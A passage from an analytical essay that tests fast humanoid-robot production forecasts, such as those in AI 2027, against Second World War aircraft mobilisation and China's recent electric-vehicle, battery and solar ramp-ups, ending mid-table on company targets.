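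Car makers built far more aircraft engines than complete aircraft. Buick, Chevrolet, Dodge, Ford, Nash-Kelvinator, Packard and Studebaker built about 346,000 engines between July 1940 and August 1945, or 43% of all American aircraft engines, based on the company totals in *The Production Record*. Ford and the Eastern Aircraft Division of General Motors together built about 20,000 complete planes, or 7% of all American planes, while the eleven leading aircraft manufacturers built about three-quarters.

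Much of the car makers' war work also took place in new buildings. Willow Run was built on farmland. The Dodge-Chicago plant, also new, had 6.3 million square feet of floor space. Smithsonian Magazine lists it among the largest projects of the Defense Plant Corporation, a government body that oversaw the construction of munitions plants and leased them to manufacturers. Existing car factories did switch to making military vehicles, which are much more like cars than bombers are.

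Car makers were better suited to making engines than airframes, but even engine production started slowly. Time's *Production Fact Fancy*, written before Ford's aircraft-engine plant opened, reported that Ford could make at most 4,500 engines by mid-1942. Pratt & Whitney, whose engine design Ford was copying, would make four or five times as many in that time. Ford built 57,000 by the end of the war.

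The car industry's suppliers may have mattered as much as its assembly plants. In 1940 and 1941, many small firms preferred their regular customers to uncertain war contracts, and aircraft companies struggled to find subcontractors until the government cut back civilian car production. Subcontractors eventually made about 30% of airframe weight. This supports the objection, raised against Todd's estimate, that converting car plants is not enough unless their suppliers convert too.

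### What ran short

The input that limited aircraft production changed as output grew. Managers and engineers were scarce from the beginning. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. Lilley and colleagues' 1947 study, quoted in *The Production Record*, lists the time needed to expand management and form working teams as one of the main limits on how fast the industry could expand.

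Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, ran short from 1940 to 1942. The firms that made them were small and specialised, and could not easily expand. In the spring of 1941 four engine makers, including Ford, were behind on deliveries because they lacked tools. An aircraft plant in Omaha was due to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half of them. Subcontractors that lacked tools also delivered parts late, which delayed the firms they supplied. By the end of 1942 the industry had most of the tools it needed.

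Aluminium then became the main worry. In 1940 a single company produced all the country's primary aluminium, and the government's early forecasts of demand were far too low. Even when there was enough metal overall, plants could lack the forgings, extruded shapes or high-strength sheet that aircraft required. Some manufacturers hoarded what others needed, and as late as January 1942 the Navy was using aluminium for ship galleys and soda fountains. Rationing and better ways of working the metal had largely ended the shortage by late 1943. A year later, a jump in demand for large bombers brought it back, and the Army released 1,000 soldiers to work in an aluminium plant.

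In March 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed late deliveries on poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed a shortage of materials. The disagreement matters for AI scenarios because a superintelligence might largely prevent hoarding, bad forecasts and late orders, which are failures of information and planning. It could also tell managers what to do next, but it could do much less about a smelter or machine-tool plant that had yet to be built. Ilzetzki finds that, even under wartime pressure, plants' spending on structures and equipment was closely related to the floor space they had in use nine months later.

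Japan's advance cut off most of America's natural rubber supply when synthetic production was close to zero. Denain and Rivière note that building a replacement industry took four years and massive government funding. Once production was under way, it grew 4.65-fold a year, the fastest rate in their comparison and enough to multiply output a hundredfold in three years if sustained.

### The feasibility dispute

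In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. According to Ilzetzki, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. American plants built almost that many in 1942 and nearly twice as many in 1944.

The better-known dispute came in 1942. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt raised the targets to 60,000 planes in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, along with tens of thousands of tanks and guns and millions of tons of shipping. Nathan and Kuznets were by then at the War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry. They added up the requirements of all the programmes and found that the total exceeded what the economy could produce in the time. The Army's supply chief rejected their conclusion, but the military chiefs cut the 1943 programme before the end of 1942. Aircraft production reached 80% of Roosevelt's original target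 in 1942 and 69% in 1943.

Nathan and Kuznets were therefore too pessimistic about how much the country could eventually produce, but right that the targets were too high for their deadlines. By adding up demand across products, they also found conflicts that planners could not see by checking one product at a time. There may be enough steel for the tanks or for the ships, but not for both. The same problem would arise in a scenario where robots, data centres, power stations and weapons all expand at once.

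Targets that exceed capacity also waste resources, since firms start work they cannot finish and hoard scarce materials. From the second quarter of 1943, the government's Controlled Materials Plan allocated steel, copper and aluminium directly. The plan worked because these three metals went into almost everything, so the government could set the size of each programme by controlling its supply of them. *The Production Record* credits the plan with a smoother flow of materials throughout the munitions industry.

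### What pressure did to productivity

The labour needed to build a B-17 bomber's airframe fell from 54,800 hours in 1942 to 18,600 in 1944. Ilzetzki shows that the aircraft records make it hard to prove the usual explanation, which is that workers and managers improve with practice. Plants that had built more planes had already been more productive during the previous 12 months. The government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so high productivity could have led to the large output rather than resulted from it.

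To get round this, he uses changes in which kinds of plane the military wanted. When it wanted more bombers, for example, every bomber plant was likely to receive larger orders, however well it was doing. He finds that 1% more demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. If the same ratio held for larger changes, doubling orders would raise output per hour by about a quarter. The gain was 60 to 100% larger in plants that were already using their capacity heavily. These were the plants that adopted assembly lines and sent more of their work to other firms when orders rose.

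Even at the busiest point, in late 1942, the median airframe plant was using only 52% of the hours it could have worked with a full shift around the clock, according to Ilzetzki's measure of capacity. Robots, which don't need sleep, could in principle have nearly doubled its output without any new floor space, provided that its suppliers kept up.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, study a much wider range of goods. They assembled 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and ground vehicles, and cost data for more than 500 military products. In most industries, firms gain experience as time passes, so it is hard to tell whether costs fall because a firm has made more units or because technology in general has improved. War orders surged, levelled off and then fell, which makes the two effects easier to separate. Lafond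 and colleagues conclude that experience and general technological progress each account for about half of the fall in costs, though the effect of experience varied greatly between products.

This makes it less certain that a very fast ramp-up would follow a steep learning curve. If half of the proportional decline in Todd's example came from the passage of time, and all ten doublings happened within a year or two, the cost of a $100,000 robot would fall only to about $33,000, instead of $11,000. AI research might bring about the other half of the decline sooner, but the wartime data cannot show that.

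### From wartime growth to a robot forecast

To estimate how quickly robot production could grow, Denain and Rivière use past demand shocks, sudden jumps in demand that lead buyers to pay for the fastest possible expansion. For each case, they compare the annual multiplier before the shock with the one after it. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
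|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | 5 months |
| World drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

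They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the acceleration in the most comparable cases, which are fighters, tanks and shells. This leaves out rubber, which is higher, and drones, which are lower. Applying this range to the current growth of each kind of robot gives doubling times of 10–16 months for mature products such as robotic arms, drones and robot vacuums, and 5–8 months for four-legged robots.

For humanoids, they suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 a year and output is doubling every nine months. A nine-month doubling time is an annual multiplier of 2.52, so the calculation over three years runs roughly as follows:

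low: 2.52 × 1.4 = 3.5 a year; 200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million

high: 2.52 × 2.2 = 5.5 a year; 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 34 million

Denain and Rivière estimate that output would reach 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, before they lower the figure to allow for factories and parts. Output would reach a million a month between spring 2030 and spring 2031, well over a year later than in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Without any shock, output would still reach about 3 million a year by the end of 2030 if it doubled every nine months.

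Most of the growth in this projection therefore comes from the assumption that humanoids are already doubling every nine months when the shock hits. No case in the table grew 5.5-fold a year. If humanoid production instead grew at the wartime rates, 200,000 a year would become 1.4 million after three years at the Soviet tank rate, 4.4 million at the fighter rate, 10 million at the heavy-bomber rate (a 51-fold rise in the three years after 1941) and 18 million at the American tank rate. Multiplying the growth rates makes sense if a demand shock speeds up whatever growth is already under way. But if physical constraints such as the time to make machine tools limit growth, the wartime rates are a better guide.

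The acceleration also depends on when the shock is assumed to have started. American aircraft production nearly tripled in 1940, then grew 3.2-fold in 1941 and 2.5-fold in 1942, so growth slowed after the shock if it is dated to Pearl Harbor. The figure of 2.8 for fighters is also somewhat high. Official fighter deliveries rose 2.4-fold in 1942, 2.2-fold in 1943 and 1.6-fold in 1944, so the 2.8 must come from a different series or an earlier period. Using 2.4 would lower the acceleration for fighters from 2.2 to 1.9.

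### Drones and shells

The drone figure has a more serious problem. Denain and Rivière give growth of 1.32-fold a year for world production of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. That is too slow to fit their account of Ukrainian FPV production rising from small workshops to more than 2 million a year. It is close to their estimate for drones of every kind, whose output doubles every 33 months, or grows 1.29-fold a year. The row therefore probably covers the whole drone market, in which military models are a minority.

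Ukraine's own drone output grew far faster. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Cat Buchatskiy says the country had about 3,000 drones in February 2022, nearly all of them imported. According to *Industrial Scaling*, an essay on a personal website, FPV drone output grew from a few thousand in 2022 to more than 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the number of manufacturers rose from about ten to 500. If output was 5,000 in 2022, reaching 2 million two years later would mean it grew twentyfold each year. The starting figure is rough, but even if it were three times as high, output would still have grown more than tenfold a year.

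Ukraine could do this because FPV drones are small and simple enough for workshops to assemble without a purpose-built factory, and the world's electronics industry already made most of the parts in large numbers. Ukraine mainly had to scale up assembly rather than a whole supply chain. Humanoid production could grow in a similar way only while suppliers still have parts to spare.

A simple product doesn't guarantee a fast ramp-up. Artillery shells are much less complicated than fighter planes, but American and European shell output grew only 1.7-fold a year. These countries were supplying a war, not fighting for survival, and didn't reorganise their economies around it. A robot boom that relied on ordinary contracts and permits might resemble this ramp-up more than those of 1942.

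### Selection, compulsion and finished designs

The list of cases is biased towards successes because people remember and study the mobilisations that worked. As a check, aircraft output in each country's best year between 1940 and 1944 grew 1.9-fold in Britain and Japan and 1.6-fold in Germany, according to the totals in *The Production Record*. All three were fighting for survival and wanted as many planes as they could get. The United States had the advantages of a much smaller aircraft industry to start from, more spare resources and factories that were not being bombed. A robot industry would also start from a small base, but would lose that advantage as it grew.

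Governments also had powers that companies lack. American government purchases rose from 9% of GDP to 44% during the war, and aircraft alone reached 10% of pre-war GDP, equivalent to roughly $3 trillion a year in today's economy. Most contracts covered the manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee, so firms risked little by expanding. The government froze wages, restricted civilian production and sometimes insisted that companies replace their managers. In *World War II*, a review of the economic research, Jaworski and Fishback (2014) emphasise how costly this mobilisation was. Private investors might fund a robot boom, but they could not order car makers to stop selling cars. However, Denain and Rivière point out that machines able to do most manual work could create a larger demand shock than any of their cases, with stronger incentives to solve each bottleneck.

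Mass production is hard to combine with a changing design, even with a government's backing. The Army Air Forces kept assembly lines on standard models and sent finished planes to separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. The output figures therefore include many planes that still needed work before they could be used in combat. The figures also don't reflect a shortage of spare parts, which became so severe in 1941 that the Air Corps used about a fifth of its new planes to supply them. Robots that wear out quickly or need frequent redesign would cause similar problems, which factory output figures would not show.

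Design work on all twelve major combat planes listed in *The Production Record* began before Pearl Harbor, so the great rise in output did not rely on new inventions. Designs begun after 1938 took about three years on average to reach the 500th delivery, and the fastest, the P-51 fighter, took two. How far this applies to robots depends on what today's machines lack. If Binder is right that control is what they lack, better software could make existing designs useful almost at once, and manufacturers could start from a position like that of aircraft makers in 1941. If useful robots need new hands, joints or sensors, manufacturers would spend part of the ramp-up developing and testing a machine before it made sense to build a factory for it.

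## Peacetime records of China's electric cars, batteries and solar panels

Chinese factories made about 85,000 electric vehicles in 2014 and 16.6 million in 2025. *AI 2027* has annual robot production rise from 200,000 to 12 million in a single year, and the Chinese record covers that whole range. American aircraft plants never built 100,000 planes in a year, so their record is weak evidence on whether an industry can keep doubling once it makes millions of machines.

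Chinese statistics count "new energy vehicles", which are mostly battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids but also include electric buses and lorries. SteelOrbis' *CAAM* (2026) gives the 2025 total as 16.626 million, up 29% from 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts only cars in its *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) and gives a total of 16 million, out of nearly 22 million worldwide.

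The table gives output for the electric-vehicle industry, BYD (its largest firm), battery cells and solar modules (finished panels). Annual multipliers are in brackets. Those for 2026 compare part of the year with the same months of 2025.

| Year | Electric vehicles (million) | BYD (million) | Battery cells (GWh) | Solar modules (GW) | Solar-module capacity (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
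| 2020 | 1.37 (1.1) | 0.43 | 83 | 125 | – |
| 2021 | 3.55 (2.6) | 0.75 (1.7) | 220 (2.6) | 182 (1.5) | 359 |
| 2022 | 7.06 (2.0) | 1.88 (2.5) | 546 (2.5) | 289 (1.6) | 552 (1.5) |
| 2023 | 9.59 (1.4) | 3.05 (1.6) | 778 (1.4) | 499 (1.7) | 920 (1.7) |
| 2024 | 12.89 (1.3) | 4.30 (1.4) | 1,097 (1.4) | 627 (1.3) | 1,156 (1.3) |
| 2025 | 16.63 (1.3) | 4.54 (1.05) | 1,756 (1.6) | 575 (0.9) | 1,089 (0.9) |
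| 2026, part | 14.5 to October (1.1) | 4.13 to November (1.0) | 2,078 to October (1.6) | 201 to June (0.65) | – |

The national totals come from the industry associations for cars, batteries and solar power. The software vendor Tridens Technology compiled BYD's figures up to 2024, and the 2025 figure is from Best Selling Cars' *2025 (Full Year) Global*. BYD's totals for 2020 and 2021 include petrol cars, which it stopped making in 2022. It sold about 600,000 electric vehicles in 2021, and its electric output roughly tripled the next year.

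The solar series is less reliable. TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* (2026) reports the solar association's finding that module output fell 8.4% in 2025, which implies 627 GW for 2024, but the association's first count for 2024 was 588 GW. In December 2025, the association was still reporting that output for January to October had risen 13.5%, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years* (2025). The association presumably revised its 2024 figure upwards between these two reports, but with either figure, the rapid growth ended after 2023.

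Batteries are the only one of these products still growing quickly. IT之家's *10 月我国动力和储能电池合计产量 245.1GWh，同比增长 43.6%* (2026) reports that cell output in the first ten months of 2026 was 61% higher than a year earlier and already exceeded the total for all of 2025. Part of the growth came from grid-storage batteries, whose sales doubled. Electric-vehicle output rose about 13% over the same months, according to Kiến Thức's *Sản lượng ôtô Trung Quốc tăng trưởng thấp nhất trong 4 năm* (2026). BYD's output was down 9% by July, according to its *Production and Sales Volume for July 2026* (2026), but was level with 2025 by the end of November, according to 财中社's *比亚迪11月新能源汽车产销量均超过50万辆* (2026). Solar-module output fell 35% in the first half of the year.

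### Growth above a million a year

The next table shows the years in which each product's output passed 1%, 10% and 50% of its recent level. It also shows the fastest growth over two consecutive years from a starting output of at least a million vehicles a year, or a similar physical quantity of the other products. For batteries, that quantity is about 60 GWh of cells, enough for a million electric cars. For solar, it is about 30 GW of modules, which weigh about as much as a million electric cars, assuming 1,500 kg per car and 28 kg per 550-watt panel. The early dates for batteries and solar are approximate.

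| Product | Full scale | 1% | 10% | 50% | Best two years, annual multiplier | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 16.6 million | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 | 2.3 (2021–22) | 10 months |
| BYD, electric only | 4.5 million | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 | 1.5 (2023–24) | 20 months |
| Battery cells | 1,756 GWh | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 | 2.6 (2021–22) | 9 months |
| Solar modules | 600 GW | 2010 | 2017 | 2023 | 1.7 (2022–23) | 16 months |

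Electric vehicles took six years to go from 1% to 10% of their 2025 output, and two more to reach 50%. If production eventually doubles again, going from 1% to 10% of that higher level would still have taken six years, but going from 10% to 50% would have taken four. Solar modules took about seven years to go from 1% to 10%, and another six to reach 50%.

The best rate for batteries is close to the 2.8-fold growth of American fighter production, at a far larger scale. It is high partly because it is measured from 2020, a pandemic year. Inovev's *Production of PHEVs and BEVs (NEVs) in China may surpass 1.5 million* notes that electric-car output fell 39% in the first half of that year. From 2019 to 2022, output of both vehicles and cells doubled about every 14 months.

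Even this surprised people in the industry. Inovev, a car-market data firm, thought output might pass 1.5 million in 2021, but it reached 3.5 million. CAAM, the Chinese carmakers' association, had expected rapid growth but warned that a chip shortage would affect production. A forecast made only a year ahead can therefore be too low by more than half, which is a reason not to dismiss a fast robot ramp-up just because experienced people find it implausible.

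The highest growth rate came much earlier, in 2015, when electric-vehicle production rose 4.3-fold to 366,000, according to MarkLines' *CATARC report* (2016). Humanoid output is growing at about that rate now. Electric-vehicle production then grew by about half in each of the next three years and shrank slightly in 2019. An analyst who assumed in 2015 that output would keep quadrupling every year would have forecast over 20 million vehicles for 2018, but the actual figure was 1.27 million.

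Tesla also grew more slowly as it became larger. Its deliveries rose 2.4-fold in 2018, to about 245,000 cars, and then 1.4- to 1.9-fold a year to reach 1.81 million in 2023. They fell slightly in 2024 and again in 2025, to about 1.63 million (Shenzhen Government Online, 2026). Since 2014, Tesla's output has more than doubled only in 2018, though Todd cites it as a company whose output did so in many years.

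### Why output grew so fast

China spent more than a decade building up its electric car industry. The country could make 2,100 plug-in vehicles a year in 2008, according to the encyclopedia article *Plug-in electric vehicles in China*. The government wanted to raise that capacity to 500,000 by the end of 2011, but electric vehicles made up less than 0.01% of new-car sales from 2009 to mid-2012. Most of the electric vehicles on the road by 2014 belonged to public fleets, according to *Plug in electric vehicles in China*. A 2017 plan, described by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), aimed for 2 million a year in 2020 and 7 million in 2025. The industry fell a third short of the 2020 target but met the 2025 target three years early.

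Chinese firms had been making battery packs and motors for about ten years when large numbers of private buyers began to want electric cars. A humanoid industry that started its ramp-up at the end of 2027 would have had less time to learn which designs last and which parts fail. But it could use the car industry's batteries, motors and power electronics, many of which the car industry had to develop itself.

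Subsidies kept the industry growing before its products could compete on price. Their effect was easiest to see when the government reduced them. Inovev attributes the 2019 fall in output to subsidy cuts, and in April 2020 the government extended the remaining subsidies to 2022. In 2026 it replaced a full exemption from purchase tax with a 50% reduction, and Kiến Thức reports that electric-car sales to Chinese drivers were lower than a year earlier in each of the first ten months. Local governments and state-owned banks also gave factories cheap land and loans. The effect of this help is harder to measure, but it let firms keep building when private lenders might have stopped funding them.

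The suppliers are also unusually close together. According to the IEA, China made over 80% of the world's battery cells in 2025, about 85% of the cathode active material and more than 90% of the anode active material. In the city of Ningde, the battery maker CATL has plants that can make 330 GWh of batteries a year, and more than 90 suppliers and customers have set up nearby, according to the Fujian government (2026). A manufacturer there can get new parts and repairs locally.

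Electric lorries show how much an established supply chain can help a new product. China built more than 400,000 in 2025, more than in the previous five years combined. Firms that had never sold a diesel lorry took almost 30% of the market, and CATL supplied 80% of the batteries. European and American start-ups had no such supply chain at home, and Nikola, Proterra, Arrival and several others went bankrupt. Scania, an established Swedish lorry maker, struggled to get cells from Northvolt, a European battery company that later failed. The IEA attributes more than 40% of the gap in cell production costs between Europe and China to Europe's lower manufacturing efficiency. This suggests that manufacturers need experienced staff and suppliers as well as money and a known design.

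Many firms also made nearly the same product. IT之家 reports that lithium iron phosphate, one of several battery chemistries, accounted for 87% of the battery capacity that Chinese vehicle makers installed in October 2026. The ten largest solar manufacturers made only 64% of China's modules in 2025, and dozens of smaller firms made similar panels. Once most firms use one design, equipment makers can sell the same production line many times, and a newcomer can buy it instead of developing its own. Robot makers could benefit in the same way, but only after they had settled on a design worth copying.

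China's battery industry grew much faster than any single plant could by building many plants in parallel. The IEA warns that a new battery factory can take more than five years to go from its first output to nearly full production, yet China's total cell output rose 6.5-fold in two years. If ten plants open together and each is running at 40% after two years, they make as much as four plants at full production. A robot industry could also grow this way if it could get machine tools and engineers for every plant at once.

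Electric cars could also replace petrol cars, an advantage that a wholly new product would lack. China made about 24 million petrol and diesel vehicles in 2020 and 18 million in 2025, while electric output rose by 15 million. About 40% of the increase therefore replaced other vehicles, and manufacturers could reuse much of the existing production system, from paint shops to suppliers of seats and glass. This supports the scenarios' idea of converting car factories, although the conversion was from one kind of car to another and took years.

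As output grew, prices fell and brought in more buyers. Slides from the IEA (2026) show battery-pack prices falling as cumulative cell production rose, with the lowest prices in China. IEA PVPS (2026), the agency's solar research programme, reports that solar-module prices have dropped by more than 60% since 2023 and attributes the drop to overcapacity. Part of the drop therefore reflects lower profits rather than cheaper manufacturing, so a learning curve fitted to recent Chinese prices would exaggerate how much manufacturing experience reduces costs.

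### Idle plants and losses

Chinese solar-module plants ran at 53% of capacity in 2025. At full capacity, they would have made 1.6 times as many modules as the whole world produced that year. The five largest firms had 48.2% of output but only 37.8% of capacity, according to OPIS's *China’s Solar Growth to Slow Amid Rising Overseas Demand*, so their plants ran at about two-thirds of capacity and everyone else's at about 44%.

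Caixin Global (2026) reports that capacity further up the supply chain grew during 2025 by 9% for polysilicon (the raw material), 11% for wafers and 7% for cells, although there was already far too much. The construction lag is probably part of the reason, since firms finished plants they had started in better years. The price of polysilicon had already fallen from $32.70 a kilogram in February 2023 to $4.40 in May 2024, according to PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* (2025). Energy Update's *Chinese PV Industry Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 polysilicon makers were running at 32% of capacity and still producing more than they could sell.

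The losses are large even for established firms. Daqo, a leading polysilicon producer, lost $170.5 million in 2025 on revenue of $665.4 million, according to pv magazine (2026). TCL Solar expected to lose at least 3.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, a smaller loss than the year before. It is also spending 2.6 billion yuan to convert production lines to a newer type of cell, so some of the capacity that firms rushed to build is out of date as well as idle.

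Carmakers are in only slightly less trouble. China's car industry had a profit margin of 4.1% in 2025, the lowest on record, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). The IEA estimates that plants that can build electric cars have a capacity of 29 million a year, against output of 16 million, though some of them also make petrol cars. Firms have turned to exports. Global Times' *China's NEV exports hit 606,000 units in October, up 140% year-on-year* (2026) reports that 4.6 million electric vehicles were exported in ten months. IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) estimates that more than a million exported Chinese electric cars were still unsold in mid-2026.

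Dozens of firms built factories without waiting to see whether their competitors' output would meet demand, which sped up growth but also caused much of this waste. A single careful planner would have wasted less, but might also have built less by 2023.

### Face masks in early 2020

Production of simple goods can grow far faster. On 29 February 2020, Chinese factories made 116 million face masks, 12 times as many as on 1 February, according to China's economic planning agency. Output doubled about every eight days. BYD, which had never made masks before, was producing 5 million a day by mid-March.

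Even this figure overstates how quickly factories expanded. Mask-making capacity rose 5.2-fold over the same four weeks, and the rest of the increase came from plants resuming production after the New Year holiday. Capacity could grow this fast because a mask consists of a few layers of cloth, a wire and two loops, and one fairly simple machine can make thousands an hour. A company with good engineers could build such a machine in a week or two.

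The filter layer was harder to make because it needs a special cloth made on more complicated equipment. The cloth soon ran short, and its price rose steeply. A humanoid robot has dozens of parts that are at least as hard to make as filter cloth, so the record for masks, like that for Ukraine's small drones, is a guide only to how fast final assembly can grow when all the parts are in stock.

### Compared with the war and the scenarios

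The table shows how long the 60-fold rise in the race ending of *AI 2027* would take at various rates.

| Rate of growth | Annual multiplier | Time from 200,000 to 12 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 60 | 1 year |
| Denain and Rivière's demand shock | 3.5–5.5 | 2.4–3.3 years |
| US fighters, Second World War | 2.8 | 4 years |
| Chinese battery cells, 2021–22 | 2.6 | 4.4 years |
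| Chinese electric vehicles, 2021–22 | 2.3 | 5 years |
| Chinese electric vehicles, as it happened | 1.6 on average | about 9 years |

The last row is the most direct comparison, since China's electric-vehicle industry went from one figure to the other between early 2015 and spring 2024. The scenario is about nine times faster. With the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, the same path would take almost two years, and robots would reach a million a month in late 2029 rather than late 2028. If the industry had kept up its best two-year pace throughout, a fivefold speed-up would cut the time to one year. Peacetime growth rates could therefore be enough for the scenario, but only if an industry kept up its best pace through nearly six doublings, which none of these Chinese industries did at this scale, and AI made that growth five times faster.

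Slower scenarios also require rapid growth. In romeo's story, the number of Chinese robots doubles every 11 or 12 months for eight years. China's electric-vehicle output grew almost that fast between 2020 and 2023, but over the ten years from 2015 it doubled about every 22 months.

The scenarios look much more plausible when production is compared by weight. Twelve million humanoids of 80 kg each would weigh about a million tonnes. China's electric-vehicle output rose by 3.7 million in 2025, a year of only moderate growth, and those extra cars weigh over 5 million tonnes. At Todd's conversion of nine robots per car, the same expansion would have added 33 million robots a year. At one robot per car, it would have added 3.7 million, and reaching 12 million would take more than three years of such increases. Growth rates matter a great deal if most of a robot's parts have to come from suppliers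 that are still small. They matter less if Todd's ratio is right, because an industry that is already huge can make millions of robots without doubling.

### Demand set the pace

None of these industries was growing as fast as it physically could. Buyers took as many cars and panels as they wanted at the going price, and manufacturers built factories when they expected a profit. With nearly half of its solar module capacity idle, China could have raised output 1.9-fold in 2025 without building new plants, provided that its suppliers kept up. Output fell instead. Capacity is a better measure than output of how fast firms can build. It grew 1.6-fold a year from 2021 to 2023, but that growth also reflected commercial choices.

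Demand for solar installations in China can change abruptly. Bernreuter Research's *China's solar market is more dynamic than doomsayers predict* finds that, apart from one downturn, annual growth since 2013 has ranged from 13.5% to 148%. After the downturn, the market took four years to pass its 2017 record. From June 2025, new projects had to bid for access to the grid and sell at market prices. According to TaiyangNews' *CPIA* (2026), developers installed over 92 GW in May 2025 to beat the deadline, but only 72 GW in the whole first half of 2026. Installers could evidently work many times faster than usual, at least for a month and with the panels already made.

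A boom in robots that could do most manual work would face much less of this limit, at least at first, so it could grow faster than the Chinese industries did. But the Chinese growth rates aren't typical of peacetime industry. Like the wartime cases, batteries, electric cars and solar panels are selected successes, in a country whose government spent heavily on manufacturing for two decades. By comparison, electric-vehicle production in North America grew by 10% in 2025, after shrinking the year before.

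## Robot output today and companies' targets

Weak demand also holds back humanoid makers, though other kinds of robot sell in the millions. The table gives estimates by Denain and Rivière, with doubling times based on growth between 2022 and 2025. The last column has the nearest 2025 figures from the International Federation of Robotics.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Annual multiplier | Federation's count |
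|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 | 7,000 sold |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 | – |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.1 | over 600,000 industrial robots installed |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2 | 34.2 million consumer robots sold |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3 | – |

The two sources agree fairly well on robotic arms, since the federation's growth figure of 11% for 2025 is close to the 9% a year that a 98-month doubling time implies. Almost all of the 2025 growth came from China, where installations rose by nearly 60,000 to 354,000. The rest of the world installed about 246,000, roughly the same as in 2024, judging by Reuters's total for that year. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so it doesn't expect growth to speed up.

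The totals for household robots match, but the growth rates differ. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), consumer robot sales rose 37% in 2025. At that rate they would double in about 26 months rather than 42. The federation bases this figure on a sample of 238 service robot suppliers. The sample changes every year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing reports from different years.

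Four-legged robots are probably the best guide to how fast output of a new type of robot can grow once it has ordinary customers. Firms buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics, an American pioneer, and the cheapest cost about $1,600. Even with prices that low, output has grown 2.3-fold a year, much slower than the fourfold growth of humanoids.

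### How many humanoids?

Counts of humanoids for 2025 range from about 7,000 to about 18,000. The federation's 7,000 includes only robots taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial and professional work other than research and entertainment. That leaves out much of the market, including the G1 from the Chinese firm Unitree, which is about 1.3 metres tall and had the most shipments of any model, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The 18,000 figure follows from a Xinhua report, cited in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), that Chinese firms shipped 14,400 humanoids, about eight in ten worldwide.

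Manufacturers also disagree about whether a humanoid needs legs. AgiBot, a Shanghai firm, became the largest maker in 2026 partly by selling robots with a human-like torso on a wheeled base. Unitree says these aren't humanoids and points to the 18,000 two-legged robots it has built since it started. AgiBot's total reached 20,000 in September 2026, presumably including the wheeled models.

Humanoid robot shipments kept growing quickly in 2026. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, up from 5,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 in the third quarter, according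 to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

If the fourth quarter only matches the third, shipments in 2026 will total about 54,000. That is 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025, which means a doubling time of about seven months. Reaching Bank of America's forecast of 90,000, cited by Reuters, would require about 52,000 shipments in the fourth quarter.

Third-quarter shipments were about 5,000 higher than the quarterly average for the first half, and more than half of the increase came from UBTech, a Shenzhen firm. Counterpoint's market shares imply that UBTech's shipments rose from about 500 robots a quarter to 3,200, helped by a new range of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. Unitree's rose from about 3,500 a quarter to 4,200, while AgiBot's fell slightly, to about 4,600.

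### Many manufacturers, few customers

In November 2025 China's economic planning agency warned of a possible bubble in humanoids, with more than 150 firms in the market and many making near-identical products. Sales figures give some support to the warning. The five largest firms, all Chinese, shipped 86% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. All other firms together shipped about 3,000. Even if none of those came from foreign firms, China's other makers would have averaged fewer than 25 each.

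China's solar industry built too many factories after its output had reached hundreds of gigawatts, whereas humanoid makers risk doing so while making a few tens of thousands of robots a year. Spare capacity would help in a sudden ramp-up because the production lines and trained staff would already be in place. But investors who had lost money on it might be slower to fund more factories.

Growth has been expensive even for Unitree, one of the leaders. It shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than the 5,500 it shipped in all of 2025, according to Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Its revenue for the half-year, which also includes four-legged robots, rose only 49%. Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) reports that over nine months the company's selling costs tripled and its profit before one-off items fell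 19%. Its shares, listed in August, later lost more than half of their peak value.

### Targets and deliveries

Companies' targets have been a poor guide to what they build.

| Company | Target | Built or shipped |
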